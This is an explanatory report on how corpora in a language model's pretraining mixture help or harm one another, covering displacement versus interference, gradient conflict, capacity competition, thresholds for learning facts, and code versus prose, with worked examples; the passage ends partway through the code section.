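# How Pretraining Corpora Help or Harm One Another, and How Their Order Affects the Finished Model

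## What a pretraining mixture is and what counts as harm

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building one. Developers run an enormous amount of text through the network in batches. After each batch, they adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The token budget of a run is the total number of tokens the model trains on, including repeats.

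A corpus, or source, is a body of training text of one kind or origin, such as web pages, program code or mathematics. A mixture is the set of shares in which developers draw training tokens from their corpora. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as a list of weights k₁, k₂, … kₙ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Each weight is the probability of drawing from one corpus, so the model in effect trains on the blend

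P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ

where P₁ stands for the text of the first corpus, and so on. The weights may stay the same for the whole run, or they may change according to a plan, the data schedule.

Because the weights add up to 1, increasing one corpus's share means reducing another's. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence compared three candidate mixtures for its open models. The mixture it built on was 36.8% web text, a quarter code and reasoning about code, 12.7% mathematical reasoning and 5% multilingual text. Most of the rest was machine-written text that demonstrates reasoning and planning. Another candidate raised mathematics to 23.9% while cutting web text to 24.5%.

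A corpus's share of the mixture need not be proportional to its size. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models built mainly for Japanese and English. Sampling every corpus in proportion to its size would have made their mixture 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The team instead multiplied the weight of Wikipedia, books and academic papers by eight and that of the large Japanese web corpora by four, and dropped the English web pages with the lowest educational scores. Giving a small corpus a large weight means repeating it. If a corpus of 10 billion tokens has a 5% share of a one-trillion-token budget, the model goes through it five times.

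### From pretraining to the finished model

Pretraining on a broad mixture produces a model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Before training the model to follow instructions, most developers now add a stage called mid-training, which is shorter than pretraining and uses a smaller, more valuable mixture, often rich in mathematics and code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) adds to this definition that mid-training keeps some general text in the mixture, whereas continued pretraining typically switches entirely to the specialised corpus. Post-training comes last and prepares the model for use through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score.

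The stages differ greatly in size. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. The stages are also less distinct than their names suggest, since *K2-Horizon* includes instruction-style text in pretraining and records of models using tools in mid-training.

Any change of mixture risks catastrophic forgetting, in which later training on different data destroys something the model learned earlier. Liu and colleagues measure this forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out text from the original pretraining corpus.

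### Validation loss and benchmark accuracy

Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text that the developers kept out of training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token when predicting what came next. A probability of one in eight gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero, so lower is better. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so many papers convert the loss to bits per byte to make it comparable across models.

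A model's validation loss can be measured separately on each held-out corpus. A developer who adds code to a mixture can therefore check whether the loss on prose rose or fell, and most of the evidence about harm between corpora consists of comparisons like this.

Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. It is closer to what users care about, but it is less precise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between successive checkpoints (saved states of the model), particularly in small models, and that bits per byte gives smoother trends.

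The two measures can also move in opposite directions without noise, because loss depends on the absolute probability of the right text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether the right option is more probable than the others. Suppose further training lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.020 to 0.015 and that of a wrong answer from 0.025 to 0.010. The loss on the right answer rises from 3.91 to 4.20, yet the model now picks the right option. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) documents this pattern in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise while its benchmark scores kept improving.

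The choice of held-out text also matters. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published results for models trained on two general corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage of text, RedPajama looked like the better training corpus at a given loss when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on program code. Of the 46 tasks in the original study, only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

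Other results give more support to validation loss as a measure of capability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with several model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data all fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark performance. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but only if the pretraining data stays the same. They take that condition from *LLMs on the Line* by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), which found that pretraining data determines how loss on one dataset relates to loss on another, while model size and architecture have little influence. Mixture experiments don't meet this condition because they vary the pretraining data. In these experiments, a lower loss on prose is good evidence that a model predicts prose better, but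 weaker evidence about its other abilities.

### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. It matters for mixtures because text affects the model differently when the steps are large than when they are small, and because a model scores better once its learning rate has decreased.

Most runs begin with a short warmup, during which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. The reason, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains, is that the update signals in a freshly initialised network are large enough to destabilise training. After that a constant schedule simply stays at the peak. A cosine schedule descends along a smooth curve for the whole remainder of the run. Warmup-stable-decay holds the peak for most of the run and then lowers the rate over a final stretch. For an invented run of 100,000 updates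 with a 2,000-update warmup, and a decay over the last fifth in the third case, the learning rates (in units of one ten-thousandth) would be:

| Update | Constant | Cosine | Warmup-stable-decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 80,000 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 90,000 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine learning-rate schedule used to be standard, but it requires developers to fix the length of the run in advance. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives this as the reason for the move to warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for a long stretch and lets developers decide the length later. The LLM-jp team kept its main run at the peak rate and split off a copy whenever it wanted a finished model, lowering the rate only in the copy. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*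 shows benchmark scores rising rapidly in each copy after the decay began.

The newer schedule does not seem to reduce final quality, provided the decay is long enough. In a small comparison in *IMU-1* (2026), cosine and a 20% decay both ended at a training loss of 3.125. A 10% decay ended at 3.234, worse than no decay at all, an odd result that suggests some of these differences are noise. In the LLM-jp team's longer test, on about two trillion tokens, long decays beat cosine on both loss and benchmarks.

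Experimenters sometimes choose a constant learning rate. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) used one because it compared many points along a single run, and under a decaying schedule each point would have had a different rate. This raised the final loss, but equally for every run. Models trained on different mixtures are comparable only at the same point of the same learning-rate schedule. Production runs often change the mixture and the learning rate together. For example, the larger *K2-Horizon* models stayed at their peak rate until the end of pretraining, so the rate fell mainly while they trained on the mid-training mixture.

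### Harm as a comparison

Machine-learning researchers had a name for this kind of harm before large language models existed. Negative transfer occurs when training on one corpus leaves the model worse on another than it would have been under a stated comparison. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, complained that people used the term loosely, and they proposed a measure, the negative transfer gap. In terms of corpora A and B it reads:

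gap = (loss on A after training on A and B) − (loss on A after training on A without B)

A positive gap means that B did harm. Wang and colleagues worked on image recognition, but two of their warnings apply directly to text. First, both runs must use the same training method, or the gap may reflect the method rather than the data. Second, whether B does harm depends on how much of A the model has. Almost any related text helps when there is hardly any A, but even slightly different text can do harm when there is plenty.

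The formula doesn't specify what replaces B when the developer removes it, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from that gap. The developer could shorten the run, add fresh text from A, or repeat text from A that the model has already seen.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether artificial data helps can depend on what it is compared with. The team trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. When they added the artificial data to a small amount of ordinary text (50 or 100 million tokens), it lowered the loss on ordinary text. With a billion tokens of ordinary text, the benefit disappeared. When total compute was fixed, so that artificial data left less compute for ordinary text, it never beat training on ordinary text alone. Even repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens of ordinary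 text gave a lower loss. The team also repeated an earlier experiment that had reported a gain from artificial data. With the original method of setting the network's starting parameters, they too found a gain, of 5.4% in perplexity (a measure computed from the loss). A better method helped the run without artificial data more and eliminated the difference. So both runs should use the same method, as Wang and colleagues ask, and that method should also suit the run without artificial data.

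Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, named the two main designs when they tested code against prose. In the competitive setting, the token budget is fixed, so more of one corpus means less of another. In the additive setting, the amount of one corpus is fixed and the other is added to it. The two settings let researchers separate two kinds of harm. Displacement is harm caused by replacing tokens of one corpus with tokens of another within a fixed budget. Interference is harm that remains when the amount of the affected corpus stays the same.

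Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the share of English both within a fixed total and by adding English to a fixed amount of other languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss on the other languages rose once English took half the budget or more. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, their loss barely changed, even with English at 60%. The rise in the first design therefore looks like displacement, with little or no interference. Benchmark scores in the other languages did not fall in either design.

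*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses a different standard. The paper fits a formula to 52 public models and counts a corpus as interfering with a benchmark when its tokens lower the loss on that benchmark more slowly than the total token count would predict. By this definition, books and encyclopedias interfere with coding tests. But a corpus that interferes can still leave the model better off than it would have been with no extra data, so interference is a weaker claim than harm when the amount of the affected corpus is held constant.

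### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with made-up losses, a team wants to know whether code harms a one-billion-parameter model's performance on English prose. The reference run uses 100 billion tokens of prose.

| Training data | Total tokens | Loss on held-out prose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion prose | 100 billion | 2.80 |
| 70 billion prose + 30 billion code | 100 billion | 2.84 |
| 70 billion prose | 70 billion | 2.86 |
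| 100 billion prose + 43 billion code | 143 billion | 2.79 |
| 143 billion prose | 143 billion | 2.75 |

In the competitive comparison, replacing 30 billion tokens of prose with code makes the prose loss worse by 0.04. It would be easy to conclude that code is bad for prose. But this model also saw 30% less prose, and the run on 70 billion tokens of prose alone shows what that costs by itself:

2.84 − 2.80 = (2.86 − 2.80) + (2.84 − 2.86)

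The first bracket is displacement, a loss of 0.06. The second is the effect of the code with the amount of prose held constant, a gain of 0.02. The code helped, but less than the prose it replaced would have. If the mixed run had ended at 2.89 instead, the second bracket would have been a further loss of 0.03, which would be interference. Without the run on 70 billion tokens, the team could not tell these cases apart.

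The additive comparison adds 43 billion tokens of code to the full 100 billion of prose, which again makes the mixture 30% code. Displacement cannot explain a worse prose score here, because no prose was removed. If this run had ended at 2.83, the team would have evidence of interference, as long as the gap was larger than the variation between runs that differ only in how the documents were shuffled.

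The problem with this comparison is that the additive run uses more compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the rule that Lourie, Cho and colleagues also use, so the reference run takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations and the additive run about 8.6 × 10²⁰, or 43% more. The additive run also makes 43% more updates if the batches are the same size. Some of that extra training may improve the model whatever the text is, so an unchanged prose score could hide interference that the additional updates made up for. A worse score despite the extra compute is stronger evidence of interference.

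Petty and colleagues dealt with this by training prose-only models on the same total number of tokens as their additive mixtures. The last row of the table is that control, and the run with code is 0.04 worse than it. But the control contains 43 billion more tokens of prose than the run with code, so the comparison is competitive again, at a larger budget. No control can avoid this, because the total is prose plus code, and changing the amount of code must change either the total or the amount of prose.

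Once researchers have stated what their experiment compares, three questions remain: which corpora make a model worse at which others, why this happens, and whether training on the same tokens in a different order changes the finished model.

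## How learning one corpus can help or harm another

Researchers have two main explanations for why training on one corpus affects a model's performance on another. The first is that a parameter update that improves predictions on code may also improve predictions on prose, or may worsen them. The second is that a model of a given size has limited capacity to store information, so the rare facts and skills in different corpora may not all fit, even if no single update does noticeable damage.

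### A single update

For each batch, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The simplest training method then adjusts each parameter slightly by subtracting its number multiplied by the learning rate.

Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the loss on corpora A and B, and η for the learning rate. A batch from B changes the parameters by −η g_B. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by about the movement of each parameter times the slope of A's loss in that parameter, added up over all parameters:

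change in loss on A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B comes from multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. It is positive when the gradients mostly agree, negative when they mostly oppose each other, and zero when they are at right angles. Here is an invented model with only two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and g_A = (3, 1):

| Gradient on B | Dot product with g_A | Change in loss on A after a step on B |
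|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 5 | −0.05 |
| (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | −5 | +0.05 |

The dot product is the same in either order, so a step on A would change the loss on B by the same amount as a step on B would change the loss on A. If A helps B in the long run while B harms A, the difference must come from something other than the first-order effect of one step.

Real batches usually mix the corpora. If A has share k_A of the batch and B has share k_B, the formula becomes:

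change in loss on A ≈ −η (k_A g_A · g_A + k_B g_A · g_B)

In the example, g_A · g_A is 10, so a batch containing only A lowers A's loss by 0.10. Suppose half the batch comes from B instead. If B has the gradient in the table's top row, A's loss falls by 0.075. B helps, but less than the text from A that it replaced would have, which is displacement. If B has the gradient in the bottom row, A's loss falls by only 0.025. The half-batch of A alone would have lowered it by 0.05, so B cancelled half of that gain, which is interference. The model still improves on A, so a falling loss curve does not rule out interference.

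The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the curvature of the loss, which usually makes large steps less beneficial than the formula predicts and makes the order of two steps matter. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but most optimisers rescale the gradient before applying it. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a more general version that replaces −η g_B with the optimiser's actual update.

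### Gradient conflict between real corpora

Direct measurements have found little conflict between pretraining corpora. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text in English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic, and a 750-million-parameter model on six English sources: web pages, Wikipedia, conversations, forums, books and news. During training, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of corpora, which measures how closely the gradients' directions match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. It seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between the English sources. The gradients of related languages, such as English and German, aligned more closely than those of distant ones.

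The team also tested PCGrad, an existing multi-task learning method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. In a 270-million-parameter model trained on English and Hindi, it did no better than simply mixing the two languages in every batch, as one would expect if their gradients hardly opposed each other.

Neither experiment treated program code or mathematics as a separate corpus, so those cases remain open. The runs were also short, at about 31 billion tokens, and similarity started high and declined during training. Early in training, any text teaches a model roughly the same things, such as which words are common. A model's gradients could look quite different after several trillion tokens.

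Nor does low conflict mean that a change of mixture is harmless. PiKE is also the name of the team's own method, which adjusts the proportions during training. It gives more of the batch to corpora whose gradients are large, because they promise fast progress, and less to those whose gradients vary a lot from example to example. The next table gives the perplexity, the exponential of the loss, of one-billion-parameter models trained on three languages:

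| Method | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in every batch | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |
| PiKE | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 |

German got much worse because PiKE changes only the proportions, and German's tokens went to other corpora. A version that gives extra weight to corpora with a high loss brought all three languages back to about where they were with equal shares when used at its mildest setting. On the six English sources, PiKE raised average benchmark accuracy from 46.4% with equal shares to 47.6%, although average perplexity was slightly worse.

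In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed a separate gradient for each training sample in a small model and plotted the gradients' directions in two dimensions. The samples came from SlimPajama, a collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and code. At the start of training, samples from the same source formed clear clusters. Later the clusters overlapped until the sources were hard to tell apart.

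This is compatible with the declining similarity that Li and colleagues found, because the plotting method subtracts the average gradient and so hides whatever direction all the sources share. Early gradients can therefore be strongly aligned and still form separate clusters. Later on, the differences between individual documents probably outweigh those between sources. Separate clusters also don't imply that the sources conflict. Two gradients can be far apart because they are at right angles, or because one is much longer than the other, without either corpus harming the other. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that the distance between two corpora's average gradients measures how different their texts are.

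Xu and colleagues based a mixing method, DoGraph, on this. It ignores source labels, sorts samples into 11 groups by their gradients, and sets each group's weight during training. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way averaged 37.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.4% for unweighted sampling. Most of that gain seems to come from reweighting of any kind, since an older method that weights individual samples by their loss reached 37.2%. Among the weighting rules the team tried, favouring groups whose gradients agree with the overall direction gave a slightly worse perplexity (3.15) than favouring groups whose gradients are consistent from sample to sample (3.09). Like the PCGrad result, this suggests that conflict between sources was not the main obstacle.

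There is plenty of conflict at a finer level. Mircea and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens in models of 14 to 472 million parameters. They measured how much the changes cancel out:

cancellation = 1 − |sum of all changes| / (sum of their absolute sizes)

A cancellation value of 0 means that every token's loss moved in the same direction, and a value near 1 means that improvements on some tokens almost exactly offset worsening on others. As the models' progress slowed abruptly early in training, cancellation rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts progress by a factor of ten. The changes on individual tokens also became smaller, but that accounted for only a factor of 1.5. The paper's term for this cancellation is zero-sum learning.

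Both findings can be true because a corpus's gradient is an average over many tokens, and averaging cancels most of the conflict between their individual gradients. Two corpora can have nearly compatible average gradients even while the model gets better at predicting thousands of tokens in each at the expense of others. So a small cosine similarity between corpora is weak evidence that they do not compete.

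### Competition for capacity

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) study what a model of limited size ends up learning, rather than individual updates. They extend a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Within each corpus, a few skills are very common and most are rare, with frequency falling as a power of the skill's rank in the list.

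Dai and Zheng's main assumption is a "shared head, disjoint tail". All corpora need the same common skills, such as basic grammar and simple logic, and these take up capacity only once. The rare skills of each corpus are useful only there. The model learns the common skills first and divides its remaining capacity among the rare ones. If it learns the skills of corpus A up to rank x_A, the ones it has missed cost it a loss of

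c_A / x_A^b

where c_A sets the size of the loss and b depends on how quickly rare skills become rarer. Training minimises the average loss over the whole mixture, so the model chooses x_A, x_B and so on to make the sum of these losses, each weighted by its corpus's share, as small as possible within its total capacity.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the loss on each of two corpora is 1/x, where x is the capacity devoted to it, and that the model has 100 units in total. The common skills are left out. The model minimises

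k_A / x_A + k_B / x_B, with x_A + x_B = 100

At the best division, moving one unit from A to B gains as much as it costs. The value of one more unit is k_A / x_A² for A and k_B / x_B² for B, and setting these equal gives

x_A / x_B = √(k_A / k_B)

With equal shares, each corpus gets 50 units and a loss of 0.02. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is √4 = 2, so A gets about 67 units and B about 33. Their losses are then 0.015 and 0.03.

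These shares can also come from adding B to a fixed amount of A, the additive setting. In the next table the amount of A stays at 100 billion tokens throughout:

| Tokens of B | Share of A | Capacity for A | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 100 | 0.010 | – |
| 25 billion | 0.8 | 67 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 100 billion | 0.5 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 400 billion | 0.2 | 33 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

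The loss on A triples from top to bottom, although the model sees exactly the same text from A and nothing in B contradicts it. Rare skills from A become a smaller part of what the model must predict, and more frequent skills from B displace some of them. Junk text takes up capacity in the same way.

This account has no role yet for the amount of practice a skill gets. A model may have room for a skill and still perform it badly because it has seen too few examples. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second term to the loss on each corpus, which they call noise:

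loss on A = c_A / x_A^b + (noise that shrinks as the number of tokens from A grows) + a constant

The noise term depends only on how many tokens of A the model has seen. Adding tokens of B doesn't change it, but replacing tokens of A with tokens of B makes it larger. The noise term therefore contributes to displacement but never to interference. The capacity term contributes to both.

The noise term can also explain why, in experiments, the best training mixture often differs from the mixture on which developers want the model to do well. If only capacity mattered, the two would always be identical, because training on the target mixture would already divide the model's capacity in the best way for that target. With noise, the best mixture gives extra tokens to corpora that are hard to learn. Suppose, for instance, that noise were the entire loss, and that the loss on A or B after t tokens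 of that corpus were 4/t for A and 1/t for B. A developer who cared equally about both would then minimize the total loss by giving two-thirds of the tokens to A.

Dai and Zheng checked the theory against 64 one-billion-parameter models that another team had trained on different mixtures of 17 corpora. They fitted the formula to some of the models and predicted each corpus's loss in the rest. The average error was 2.1% with the capacity term alone and 1.5% with noise included. The best older fitted formula had an error of 2.2% and needed several times as many adjustable numbers. These results are encouraging, but a formula can predict losses well without describing what happens inside the model, and Dai and Zheng never measured how much capacity a corpus occupies.

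The assumption most likely to fail is that each rare skill appears in only one corpus. Code and technical forums share a lot of specialised knowledge, and so do neighbouring languages. Dai and Zheng argue that overlap matters little, because a skill found in both corpora stays about equally frequent when their proportions change. They also generated artificial losses with up to 40% of the rare skills shared, and their formula still fitted well, but this test does not measure how much real corpora overlap.

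A more serious limitation is that the formula cannot represent one corpus helping another. It assumes that the common skills are already learned and the rare ones are unrelated, so adding B can never lower the loss on A. In experiments, adding a corpus sometimes helps and sometimes has almost no effect, as when Foroutan and colleagues added English. Their models may have had capacity to spare, or what they learned from English may have made up for the capacity it used.

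### Facts that a model never learns

The clearest evidence of competition comes from an experiment with invented people. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They chose every detail at random, so a model could not infer one from another. Each time a biography appeared in training, they reordered its sentences and reworded them from a set of templates. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a mix of these biographies and educational web pages. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and counted only exact answers as correct. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

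With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model gave these results, averaged over three runs:

| Share of biographies in the mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Even at a 10% share, the model sees every biography about 100 times but memorizes essentially nothing. With a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy jumped more sharply, from almost zero at a 30% share to about 80% at 40%. When the share was fixed and the model size varied, accuracy also stayed near zero up to some size and then climbed quickly above 60%. The jump also appeared in the validation loss, so strict scoring does not explain it.

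Longer training did not always help. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share for sixteen times as long, to 512 billion tokens. By then each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. Training the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long did not help either. At shares above 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion as the share fell. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At a 25% share, the small model needed more than twice as long as even an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares predicted.

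A check that the team ran for another purpose, to see whether batch size and learning rate mattered, is the most direct test of interference. It gave 70-million-parameter models the same number of passes through the biographies, about 400, alongside different amounts of web text:

| Tokens of biographies | Tokens of web text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 87.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 19.2 billion | 39.7% |
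| 12.8 billion | 51.2 billion | 0.5% |

In this additive comparison, the models that saw more web text remembered far less despite their extra training, so the harm is interference. The pattern held across different batch sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules.

The team also found similar thresholds for learning a procedure, when they added examples of calculating the slope between two points to a mathematics corpus. The model could not have simply memorised the answers, because it saw less than 5% of the possible problems in training and still solved 60% of the test problems.

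### Why there is a threshold

The biographies would have fitted into the model. Each person's random details contain about 46 bits of information, so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on similar biographies without any web text and found a capacity of about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model of 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million bits, and the biographies would take up roughly a tenth of that.

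Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem, the puzzle of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. A fully trained model uses each unit of capacity where it lowers the average loss the most. Web text offers diminishing returns because the first units capture common patterns and later ones capture ever rarer details. The biographies offer constant returns because their facts are all equally frequent, and so equally valuable to store. If one biographical fact is worth less than the last web detail the model has room for, they all are, and the model stores none of them. Once the facts become worth more than that detail, the model soon does best by storing them all.

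The earlier example of 100 units can show this too. Let the loss on web text again be 1/x. Suppose the facts need 20 units in total, and each unit lowers the loss on biographies by 0.0004. If r is the share of biographies, one unit is worth 0.0004r when used for facts and (1 − r)/x² when used for web text. When web text has all 100 units, these values are equal at r = 0.20, so the model learns no facts below a 20% share. As the model moves units from web text to facts, each unit left on web text becomes more valuable, so it learns the last fact only at a share of 28%. The model therefore goes from knowing none of the facts to knowing all of them between 20% and 28%. In Dai and Zheng's theory, by contrast, the first skills of any corpus are very valuable, so every corpus gets some capacity and the losses change smoothly.

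If the loss on web text falls with model size M as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/M^α, the theory gives a formula for the threshold share when that share is small:

threshold share ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

Here p is how often a given fact appears within the biographies. The share times p is the minimum frequency a fact must have in the whole training mixture, and that minimum falls with model size M as 1/M^(α+1).

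To test this, the team made some biographies much more common than others and found the rarest ones that each model reliably remembered. This minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, while the theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Published models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families showed a similar trend on questions about real people and things. That test is less precise because the team used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the facts appear in the training data, and the slope differed between families.

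The theory assumes that a model has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, and not all of the experiments meet that condition. The runs with 2.8 billion parameters used only 20,000 biographies and two billion tokens, and those with 6.9 billion parameters used only 10,000 biographies and one billion tokens. These runs also showed a threshold, but they were too short for models of that size to come close to filling their capacity. Too little training may therefore explain those thresholds better than competition for capacity does.

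Real corpora are also less uniform than a set of biographies. Wikipedia contains some facts that appear all over the web and others that appear nowhere else. Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold, so a model's overall knowledge of Wikipedia would rise gradually as Wikipedia's share of the training data increased. A developer watching the average loss might not notice that the model had learned none of the rarest facts.

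### Two remedies

The formula suggests raising the frequency of each fact without changing the corpus's share of the mixture. Gu and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The simpler one is to throw away part of the corpus. With half as many facts in the same share, each fact appears twice as often. In the worked example, this lowers the threshold from 20% to 11%. The team tested it on a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies at a 20% share:

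| Part of the biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Accuracy was lower for the smallest subsets, presumably because the test also covered people whose biographies the team had removed. The best strategy was to keep as many biographies as possible while each still cleared the threshold. When the team kept slightly more than that, the model learned almost none of them.

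The other remedy is to add a compressed version of the same facts. The team collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about some 275,000 people, along with paraphrases, and continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 10% this text. They then replaced some of the text with entries giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When the entries came to 30% of the length of the original text, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Discarding half of the people instead gave a fourfold improvement.

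Neither remedy did much damage elsewhere. In the test with invented biographies, the loss on web text was about 0.02 higher than in a model trained on web text alone, and average benchmark accuracy was about one point lower. The loss rose by the same amount in the run that kept 62.5% of the biographies, where the model memorized almost none of them, so storing facts cannot have caused the increase. The experiments therefore show much more clearly that web text crowds out biographies than that biographies crowd out web text.

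### What the mechanisms predict for larger models

Both kinds of evidence suggest that interference weakens as models grow, though the gradient evidence is less complete. Li and colleagues write that conflict is common in small language models and rare in large ones, but they measured gradient similarity at only two sizes, on different corpora, so their data do not establish a trend. Mircea and colleagues compared more sizes. Improvement slowed at a loss of 4.05 in their smallest model, which had 14 million parameters, and at 3.16 in their largest, which had 472 million. After the slowdown, doubling the length of training lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the small model and 2.4% in the large one. Larger models thus reach a lower loss before gains on some tokens start to cancel gains on others, and this cancellation slows their later progress less.

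Dai and Zheng's theory predicts that the harm shrinks gradually as the model grows. In the example with equal amounts of A and B, adding B raises the loss on A from 0.010 to 0.020 when the model has 100 units of capacity, and from 0.005 to 0.010 when it has 200. The increase is half as large, but the loss still doubles. In this theory, competition never ends because there are always rarer skills to learn, but in a larger model it is among skills so rare that losing them hardly affects the average loss.

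The knapsack account predicts sudden improvements instead. In the worked example, doubling the capacity to 200 units reduces the share a corpus needs before the model learns any of its facts, from 20% to about 6%. If a corpus had a 10% share, the smaller model would learn none of its facts and the larger model would learn all of them. A developer who tested that corpus only on the smaller model would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

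## Code and ordinary prose

Researchers have compared code and prose more carefully than any other pair of corpora. The two are easy to separate, and the comparison matters because developers add code even to models not meant for programming. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining mixture of Meta's Llama 2 and 17% of that of Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that shares of 10% to 30% are now typical.

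Before 2024, much of the evidence came from comparing finished models, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. Code Llama is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so any difference between them could come from the code or from the extra training. Two teams then trained models from scratch on controlled mixtures. Petty and colleagues found that code hurt performance on some tests of language and knowledge. In August 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues reported that code improved both reasoning and knowledge. Breaking the results down by task and by share of code resolves most of this disagreement.

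### Code added to a fixed amount of prose

Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on English web pages and code from GitHub. In their competitive setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which between 0 and 90% were code. In the additive setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of prose plus code, which made up as much as half of the total. They trained models on each mixture with five random seeds. For each task, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. A slope of 0.15 means the fitted accuracy rises by 15 percentage points between no code and all code.

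Code helped most when the answer had a formal structure. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, then tested them on familiar pieces in new combinations. For example, a phrase such as "on the mat" might describe only objects in the fine-tuning data but describe a subject in the test. On these structural cases, with simpler formulas, the slope was 0.147 in the competitive setting and 0.165 in the additive one, from a starting accuracy of under 20%. Models trained on the same total amounts of data, but only prose, got slightly worse with more training (a slope of −0.048), so longer training does not explain the gain. With more complicated formulas, accuracy on structural cases stayed around 1% for every mixture.

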